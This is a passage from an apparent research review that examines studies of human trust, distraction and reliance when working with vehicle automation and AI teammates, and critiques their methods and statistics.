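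The researchers analysed drivers' behaviour only during alerts and for 10 seconds before and after, so the study does not show how attentive people were for the rest of each trip. Alerts are also a poor measure of inattention, since about half of the silent ones began while the driver had a hand on the wheel, presumably without applying enough force. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts largely reflects that person's behaviour. About a third of the silent alerts had no usable gaze data because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems.

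### Distraction over four weeks

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, compared the same people driving with partial automation and manually. They gave 29 drivers in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks and let them decide when to use its Pilot Assist system. Analysts used video to measure how much time drivers spent on tasks that needed their hands and usually their eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table covers driving on motorways and similar roads.

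| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted when driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but ended up more distracted with it. Drivers in group C were about twice as distracted with it as without it from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers pay less attention once they have used the automation enough to trust it, and that some people reach this point almost immediately. Drivers still rarely took both hands off the wheel, doing so at most 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist in any group.

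The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B was distracted for 24.7% of its driving time, or about nine of 36 minutes, so a single long episode, such as one person eating breakfast, could account for much of it. Group A's increase in overall distraction was not statistically significant.

Group C provides far more data, but it differed from the other groups in more than its software. The researchers recruited its drivers under different criteria, and these drivers spent more than twice as long on the roads studied. Their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. They also became significantly more distracted when driving manually, which may mean they were simply getting used to the car.

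Wanting to do something distracting can also lead people to use automation. A driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch on Pilot Assist first, or may wait for a quiet stretch of road where eating and using Pilot Assist both seem safe. In either case, distraction would be more common with the automation on, even if the driver would have eaten the sandwich anyway.

### Taking back control

Laboratory studies usually measure takeover time from the moment the car prompts the driver to take over. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. On the road, drivers often take over without a prompt, so researchers need another starting point for the measurement.

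In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and left out turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off, so a takeover time measured from the switch-off would often be negative. The order partly reflects the car's design, since pressing the brake is a common way to switch the automation off.

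The researchers also measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 6 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was gaining on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

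This does not mean that the drivers reacted badly, because time to collision can keep falling even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. It starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one in front, by more than

c² / s

where c is the closing speed and s is the distance between the cars. In the example, this is 25/30, or about 0.83 metres per second squared. But if the car in front keeps a steady speed, half that much braking is enough to avoid hitting it. A driver who brakes at 0.6 will see time to collision fall at first and will still stop closing the gap with 9 metres to spare.

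Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when the automation approaches another car in a way that they would not. They first fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × (c / s)

Here v is the driver's own speed, and c / s, called looming, grows as the gap closes faster or gets shorter. If we ignore a short delay in the model, a driver at 25 metres per second in the earlier example would brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared. At half that speed, with the same gap and closing speed, the driver would brake at about 1.6 metres per second squared. Drivers therefore seem more cautious at higher speeds, even when they are gaining on the car in front equally fast.

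The researchers used this formula to predict how a person would have driven during each second of automated approach. For every 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the prediction, the odds of the automation switching off in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. Drivers may therefore treat how the car approaches as a cue to intervene. The evidence is modest, because adding the excess looming to the model only slightly raised the probability that it ranked a moment just before a switch-off above another moment, from 75.6% to 76.5%.

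The recordings came from the researchers' own drives and from volunteers who used openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people add to their cars, so these drivers may know more about automation than most. Because the cameras faced the road, the video cannot show whether a driver who braked late was looking at a phone or had seen the danger and expected the car to deal with it.

### Risk compensation

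Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a safety measure, which cancels some or all of the measure's benefit. Klauer describes a related idea, risk allostasis theory, which predicts that when automation makes driving easier, drivers will make it more demanding again. They might drive faster, follow more closely or spend more time on other tasks.

The increase in distraction fits the theory of risk compensation, but boredom or familiarity with the car could also explain it. Evidence for the theory would have to show that drivers changed their behaviour because they thought the automation made them safer. Researchers could test this by making the automation available only in randomly chosen weeks, having people drive the same routes throughout, and asking how dangerous each trip felt. If people compensate, they should feel safer and take more risks when the automation is available,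 and become more careful when it is not.

Speed and following distance are hard to use as evidence of drivers' caution because the automation controls them. Reagan and colleagues cite a large European field trial in which time headways (the gap in front divided by one's own speed) were longer with adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set distance from the car in front. Because the cruise control was maintaining the distance, this result is weak evidence against risk compensation. The headway setting drivers chose, or the distance they kept after switching the system off, would be a better measure of their caution.

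Even if drivers compensate, they may still be safer overall. Drivers in group C were distracted for 31.8% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 15.2% without it. Their overall danger from distraction would fall only if Pilot Assist made each distracted minute more than about 52% less dangerous. Reagan and colleagues expect distraction to be less dangerous with the automation, but note that nobody has demonstrated this.

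### Following and crossing near automated vehicles

Other road users often cannot tell whether a car is driving itself, especially if someone is behind the wheel, so they can respond only to how it moves. According to studies cited by Wang and Zhou, automated vehicles tend to keep longer headways than human drivers. At 25 metres per second, a 2-second headway leaves a 50-metre gap, while a 1.2-second headway leaves 30 metres. A driver in the next lane may move into the longer gap just because there is more room.

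Wang and Zhou found sudden cut-ins in 82 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers they reviewed. The study has no comparable figure for manually driven cars, so it does not show whether people cut in front of automated cars more often. A fair comparison would also need the gaps in front of both kinds of car to be the same length.

If automated cars drive more slowly than other cars, pedestrians may seem more cautious near them even when they don't care who is driving. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tests simulated pedestrians against data on real people, who crossed more often in front of faster vehicles when the time to arrival was about the same. They may have been judging partly by distance, since a car that will arrive in four seconds is 33 metres away at 30 kilometres per hour but 67 metres away at 60.

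Some people expect pedestrians and drivers to take advantage of cautious automated vehicles. If a car always stops, a pedestrian who knows this has little reason to wait for it. Earlier experiments cited in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that people readily exploit machines they expect to cooperate. To establish this on the road, researchers would have to show that people cross or cut in more often when they know a vehicle is automated, even if it moves exactly like a human-driven one. The effect should also grow as people learn that the vehicle always gives way.

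### Negotiating who passes first

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this claim with a computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed. Both could speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent changing speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. If they collided, the vehicle's player ended with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150. Games lasted about six seconds.

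The researchers first recorded 3,456 games between people. In the most successful games, one player accelerated while the other held a steady speed and let the first player pass. In less successful games, both accelerated, then either one gave way or both slowed down. The players collided when neither yielded. A better starting position or speed made a player more likely to pass first. When neither had a starting advantage, the vehicle passed first more often, perhaps because the pedestrian had more to lose.

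Another 24 people each played 72 games against four agents. Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the choices that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had made at moments from the human games. They created the four agents by giving the model different instructions. The table's scores are approximate, calculated from the paper's ratios and the only average it states, 68 points for people playing with the norm-following agent. By the same calculation, people playing one another averaged about 42.

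| Agent | Instructions | Agent's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The rules and scoring only | 21 | 10 |
| Predicting | Predict the other player's movement first | 48 | 32 |
| Cautious | Fear a collision more than you want to cross | 47 | 60 |
| Norm-following | Follow three social norms | 52 | 68 |

The three norms were to make the outcome clear early, to yield when the other player pressed ahead and go when they yielded, and to consider who had the advantage. In a test on recorded moments from the human games, the model slowed down about equally often with the cautious instructions (30.8%) and the norm-following ones (31.4%). But it accelerated only 13% of the time with the cautious instructions, compared with 25% with the norm-following ones. The norm-following agent may therefore have done better because it was more willing to go first when that made sense.

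Both players did badly in games with the basic agent. The pair lost 250 points in total if they collided and finished with at least 50 otherwise, so their low combined score implies that between about 6% and 30% of these games ended in a collision.

People scored more than the cautious agent, which would be expected if they were exploiting it. But the cautious agent still scored slightly more than people did against one another, and people scored even higher with the norm-following agent, which was less passive, than with the cautious one. The paper reports only scores, not how people's speed or yielding differed between the agents, so people may have rushed ahead of the cautious agent, or it may have let them pass without making them change speed.

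The experiment also gave people little chance to exploit caution deliberately. The researchers did not tell them that all their opponents were artificial, or which agent they were facing, so they had about six seconds to recognise a cautious one. A pedestrian who sees the same company's driverless taxis stop every day could learn much more. But a player who wrongly expected the other to stop lost only points, and people may be less willing to rely on a real car stopping.

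### Choosing a road beside AI agents

People had longer to learn in the route-choice experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. In 24 online rooms, groups of 20 players repeatedly chose between two roads for 40 rounds. Each group included 5, 10 or 15 AI agents, all based on the same language model. Participants knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones. Travel time depended on how many players chose the same road:

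time in minutes = 20 + 80 × (share of players on that road)

If players split equally between the roads, each journey took 60 minutes. Before each round, a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, but warned that many drivers might switch to it. The agents almost always avoided the named road, while people increasingly took it.

| | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents |
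|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the named road | 65% | 83% | 91% |
| Average journey, people | 61.3 min | 57.2 min | 43.5 min |
| Average journey, agents | 61.2 min | 66.5 min | 80.2 min |

In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people choosing the named road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. They probably learned this from their own journeys. Across all the rooms, people switched roads 73% of the time after a slow journey but only 22% of the time after a fast one. They did not need to understand the agents to do this. Their estimates of how many players were AI were poor, averaging 63% when the true share was 25% and 69% when it was 75%.

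Repeating the same message made learning easier. With 15 agents, the message named the same road in every round analysed, so people could do well just by staying on that road. With 5 agents, the named road changed often, and people became no more likely to choose it as the game went on.

People shortened the agents' journeys as well as their own by taking the road the agents avoided. If all 15 agents take one road and the five people take the other, the people's journeys last 40 minutes and the agents' last 80. If the people divided evenly between the roads, the agents' journeys would average 90 minutes because their road would be more crowded. Shorter journeys for people than for agents are therefore not enough to show that people exploited the agents.

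## Stated trust and behaviour in longer and more natural collaborations

In the route-choice experiment, people learned which road to take alongside AI agents but badly misjudged how many agents there were. People can evidently adapt to a partner they cannot describe accurately, so a questionnaire may miss the change in their behaviour. Longer collaborations allow a better comparison of opinion and behaviour, because people can decide how much to leave to an AI partner, see the results and decide again.

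### Trust ratings and reliance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed how closely people's trust in automation matches their dependence on it (their word for reliance). On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who said they trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

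Trust can affect what each person does even when the correlation across people is low. Suppose Anna relies on an AI whenever she rates her trust in it above 3 out of 7, and Ben only when he rates his above 5. If Anna gives it a 4 and Ben gives it a 5, Ben trusts it more but only Anna relies on it. Comparing each person's ratings with their own next decision avoids this problem. *Adjust for Trust* took this approach, noting that people's general propensity to trust had not predicted their reliance in earlier studies.

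Pooling data from people who used different systems can also be misleading. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI gave people advice with one of two kinds of explanation or with none. Across all participants, those who reported relying on the AI more also agreed with it more (r = 0.425), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both results can be true if the explanations shifted reported reliance and agreement in the same direction. However, if the two effects were equally large, the explanations would have to account for about 55% of the variation in each measure, which is implausibly high, so one set of figures may be wrong.

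Some kinds of trust may predict behaviour better than others. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people said before and after talking to an AI whether they approved of an expert's opinion. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted their final decision (a standardised effect of 0.21). Their initial opinion predicted it more than twice as strongly (0.48).

People can also rely heavily on a partner they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI's reasoning and mathematics but still turned to it more readily than to human experts, whom they trusted more. The researchers attribute this to social barriers that make experts harder to approach. These findings come from the students' own accounts rather than from records of their behaviour.

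Experience with an AI doesn't necessarily make people's reliance on it match their trust. According to *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, people who report less trust after an AI performs badly do not consistently rely on it less. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a dissertation, found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it. The spacecraft crews' trust in "Alice" also rose over three sessions, but the gap in scores did not close.

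### Five weeks with an AI teammate

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 teams of undergraduates who met in a weekly text chat to solve problems together, and used data from 48 students. Every team had an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, based on a language model. A program monitored the chat and prompted Alex to speak when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or someone fell silent. It limited Alex to about 30% of the messages.

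In nine teams, Alex challenged the group's ideas. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and pointed out contributions the group had overlooked, but it could not propose solutions or judge ideas. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, logged the chats, surveyed the students after each session and recorded spoken reflections. A technical fault ruined one session and another used a much longer task prompt, so the main analysis covers four sessions of about ten minutes each.

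Students used more social words in their replies to the supportive Alex than to the challenging one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), and its confidence interval runs from slightly negative to very large. Nixon and colleagues conclude that students adjusted their language immediately, because the difference was there from the first session and did not grow. The evidence is stronger that students wrote differently to Alex than to one another. Their replies to Alex contained fewer social words, expressions of agreement and exclamation marks.

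Students rated the supportive Alex as less helpful in every session (p < 0.001). Within each team, ratings were higher in sessions when Alex wrote more (p = 0.0005). Students' trust in AI before the study did not predict their ratings or how those ratings changed. Students seem to have judged Alex mainly by what it did, although a sample of 48 is too small to rule out a modest effect of prior trust.

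Nixon and colleagues describe the students as continually calibrating their opinion of Alex. But the ratings followed how much Alex wrote, and a teammate can write a lot without helping. Alex also wrote in response to events in the chat, so sessions in which it wrote more may have differed in other ways.

Students with the supportive Alex at first rated their team lower than students with the challenging Alex did on combining ideas and handling disagreements, but by the end they rated it higher (p = 0.015). The share of positive emotional words in their spoken reflections followed the same pattern (p = 0.017). Some of the students with the supportive Alex still called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Teams that found Alex less helpful improved more (r = 0.64), so the students may have bonded over their irritation with Alex.

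No team worked without Alex, so the study does not show whether either version was better than having no AI. The supportive Alex may have helped students work together, or the challenging one may have held back an improvement that would otherwise have happened. Both groups said "we" and "our" more often as the weeks passed, which could reflect the students getting to know one another.

### Delegating to an AI and adopting its answers

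In the quiz tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams could silence an AI teammate, whereas students could not turn Alex off. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round or game, teams chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

Each game had two kinds of question. In the first, a moderator read out clues that became easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while an early wrong one lost the team 5 and barred all its members from answering. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game to stop it from answering.

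A right answer also earned the team a three-part bonus question. For each part, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw an answer from each AI, with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. Muted AIs still gave these suggestions, so a team could use an AI's knowledge without trusting it to interrupt.

Deciding whether to mute an AI requires predicting how well it will answer questions that nobody has heard yet. The AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and the human players in 20.0% of theirs. If every error loses 5 points, an AI's answer is worth 5.6 points on average and a human's is worth 7.0. Ignoring bonuses, muting an average AI therefore helps the team only if a human teammate would get to answer at least 80% of the questions the AI would have taken. For an AI that is right half the time, the threshold is 36%.

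Adopting an answer is easier because people can compare it with what they know. A player who cannot recall a name may recognise it when an AI suggests it. The human players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and those of an AI picked at random 59.4%, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A single rating of trust would not capture both decisions, since people can have good reason to consult an AI they would not let act alone.

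The muting rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the round's theme. Teams muted AIs more often on subjects that were difficult for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the average score of eight of the nine teams, and that these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

Teams muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted it too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, and the early mutes came an average of 9.8 questions too soon. But the best moment is clear only in hindsight, and a team has to let an AI make some mistakes to learn from them. Early muting may be harder to correct, because the team no longer sees how the AI would have done. The paper also reports that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, which contradicts the other figures.

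On the bonus questions, Gor and colleagues found that people kept a wrong answer when an AI offered the right one (missed help) more often than they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one (harmful adoption).

| Situation | Missed help | Harmful adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team confident in its first answer | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
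| The two AIs disagreed | 6.2% of 581 | 4.5% of 245 |
| An AI agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

The overall rates exaggerate the difference between harmful adoption and missed help. In at least 359 of the 666 cases used to calculate harmful adoption, both AIs gave the same right answer as the team, so neither could have misled it. Leaving out these cases raises the rate of harmful adoption to at least 3.6%, close to the rate of missed help. The totals are also uncertain, because 998 and 666 add up to more than the 1,440 decisions the paper reports.

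About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But keeping an answer that one AI supported was usually sensible. When only one AI agreed with the team, the team's answer was right in at least 183 cases, compared with the 31 in which the other AI was right.

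The AIs also gave teams poor guidance on which answer to choose. When teams chose by confidence score, they were right only about half the time. People tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Explanations that showed an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were a better sign of a right answer.

Teams seemed to improve with experience. When the AIs disagreed, the share of times teams picked the right AI answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. However, the questions changed from round to round, and the tournaments ended with knockout rounds, so weaker teams may have dropped out. Following the same teams through questions of similar difficulty would show how much they had learned.

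### Dividing work with an AI partner

Even when people can't mute an AI partner, they can choose how much of a shared job to leave to it. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied this with 2,234 people who made advertisements for a think tank. The experimenters randomly assigned each person a human or an AI partner for 40 minutes and did not reveal which until afterwards. Partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace.

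People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than those with a human partner. A 25% larger share of their messages was about the task, and an 18% smaller share was social or emotional. They also made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. The AI partner wrote 58% of the text on average. Human partners averaged 50%, because both people in a human pair were counted as participants. People with AI partners submitted 50% more advertisements each, with better text but worse images.

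Ju and Aral describe the larger share of text written by the AI as delegation. But that share doesn't show whether people chose to hand over the work or the AI did it first. A program prompted the AI every ten seconds to act or wait, and the AI could insert whole passages at once. In the spaceship game studied by Goodman and colleagues, players also drew far fewer routes when the agent could draw them first.

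Ju and Aral also report that people who recognised their partner as an AI sent more messages about the task and left more of the text to it. Recognising the AI may have caused these differences, but people who exchanged more messages also had more chances to notice that their partner was an AI. Participants answered the question about their partner after the task, when they had already seen how it worked. Telling a random half of the participants at the start that their partner was an AI would separate these explanations.

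Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it does not show how working with an AI partner changes people's behaviour compared with working alone. People with AI partners may have written fewer social messages because their partner was an AI, or because people with human partners spent time being polite.

### Switching control within a task

People may want more control at some points in a task than at others. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this using a form of chess in which one partner chooses the type of piece and the other chooses its move. Before each turn, the player decided which choice to make and which to leave to the AI. Across the 381 turns analysed, eight players switched roles 133 times.

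Before switching, players looked over more of the board's height and in a less orderly way. They also switched more often in fragile positions, where one move could decide the game. Looking surprised did not significantly predict a switch (p = 0.055). In interviews, players said they let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options, and chose it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

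Moves after a switch were worse by about a tenth of a pawn on average. Players switched more often in difficult positions, so switching may not have caused the worse play. The statistical tests also treated turns as independent, although a few long games could have supplied many of them.

Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict role switches from gaze, facial expressions and the state of the game. Its accuracy was 64.7%, but players kept the same role on about 65% of turns, so always predicting "no switch" would be right about as often. The model may still have detected some switches that this rule would miss.

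Before the game, players stated a preference for one role, but this matched their behaviour in only three of eight cases. Trust ratings after the game seemed to depend on the result. The five players who won gave the AI an average of 3.5 out of 6, while the three who drew gave it 1.8, although all had played with the same AI. A rating taken at the end may therefore reflect how the game went more than the player's reasons for leaving choices to the AI.

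### Getting to know the partner beforehand

Players in the chess study had to learn the AI's strengths as they played. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested whether preparation changes how people use an AI partner. Their 60 participants played a surveillance game in which a person and an agent each flew an aircraft to identify targets and weapons. Identifying weapons was riskier because it meant flying within their range. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so players had a reason to leave that task to it.

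One group read a six-page document about how the agent worked, another had a practice round with it, and the third had only basic instructions. People could let the agent choose its own priorities, set them for it, or direct it to a particular place. All three groups set the agent's priorities more than 70% of the time.

Those who had read the document directed the agent's flight more than the others did. Those who had practised with the agent let it set its own priorities more often, especially in the first two of four rounds. Some people in the other groups said they avoided this mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the game counted.

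Both kinds of preparation made people more likely to send the agent to identify weapons (p = 0.021). The groups' strategies became more alike in the last two rounds, as unprepared players began to give the agent more of the risky work. Preparation therefore seems to have helped people find this strategy sooner, though they could also find it through experience.

Average scores hardly differed, at 1,275 without preparation, 1,287 with the document and 1,295 with practice. Bowers and colleagues argue that the document made people too cautious to get the highest scores. A player who identified all the targets, avoided damage and left the weapons to the agent would score about 1,300, close to the average in every group. To score much more, players had to take risks themselves to finish early, and many lost more points from damage than they gained. The document group's scores varied less, which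 fits this explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

### Blame when several AIs advise

People learn poorly from experience when they cannot tell which decision caused a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports on a naval game in which one AI advised players on how many aircraft to use in defence and another on how many to use in attack. Players made both decisions once a minute for up to seven minutes. They could watch the score change, but a decision could affect what happened several minutes later. The analysis covers 26 people who each played six games.

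Players became more defensive after heavy losses than after large wins (p = 0.043), but the difference between smaller losses and smaller wins was not significant. After poor results, many players who kept the same defensive strategy started their attacks later. Parakh and Feigh conclude that these players were correcting the wrong decision, because the timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack.

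Their statistics do not support this well. The regression that should test how often players changed their attack timing counts every game with a given timing, whether or not the player then changed it. For players who used similar defensive strategies, its estimates imply the following numbers of games.

| Attack timing | Poor result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 | 8 |
| Late | 6 | 17 |

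Late attacks were followed by a good result in 17 of 23 games, and early attacks in 8 of 24. Attacking later after a loss may therefore have been a sensible correction. It also meant overriding the attack adviser, which tended to recommend attacking early. The games varied in difficulty, so these figures do not prove that late attacks caused better results, but they make it hard to conclude that players blamed the wrong decision.

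Parakh and Feigh also judged players' decisions against the choices the AIs would have made without a person involved. Once a player departed from those choices, the game changed and the advisers made different recommendations. A better test would replay the same game with only the attack or only the defence changed, to measure how much each contributed to the loss.

Players also rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the paper analyses only how they played. Comparing the ratings with decisions in the next game would show whether players lost trust only in the adviser they later overrode or in both advisers.
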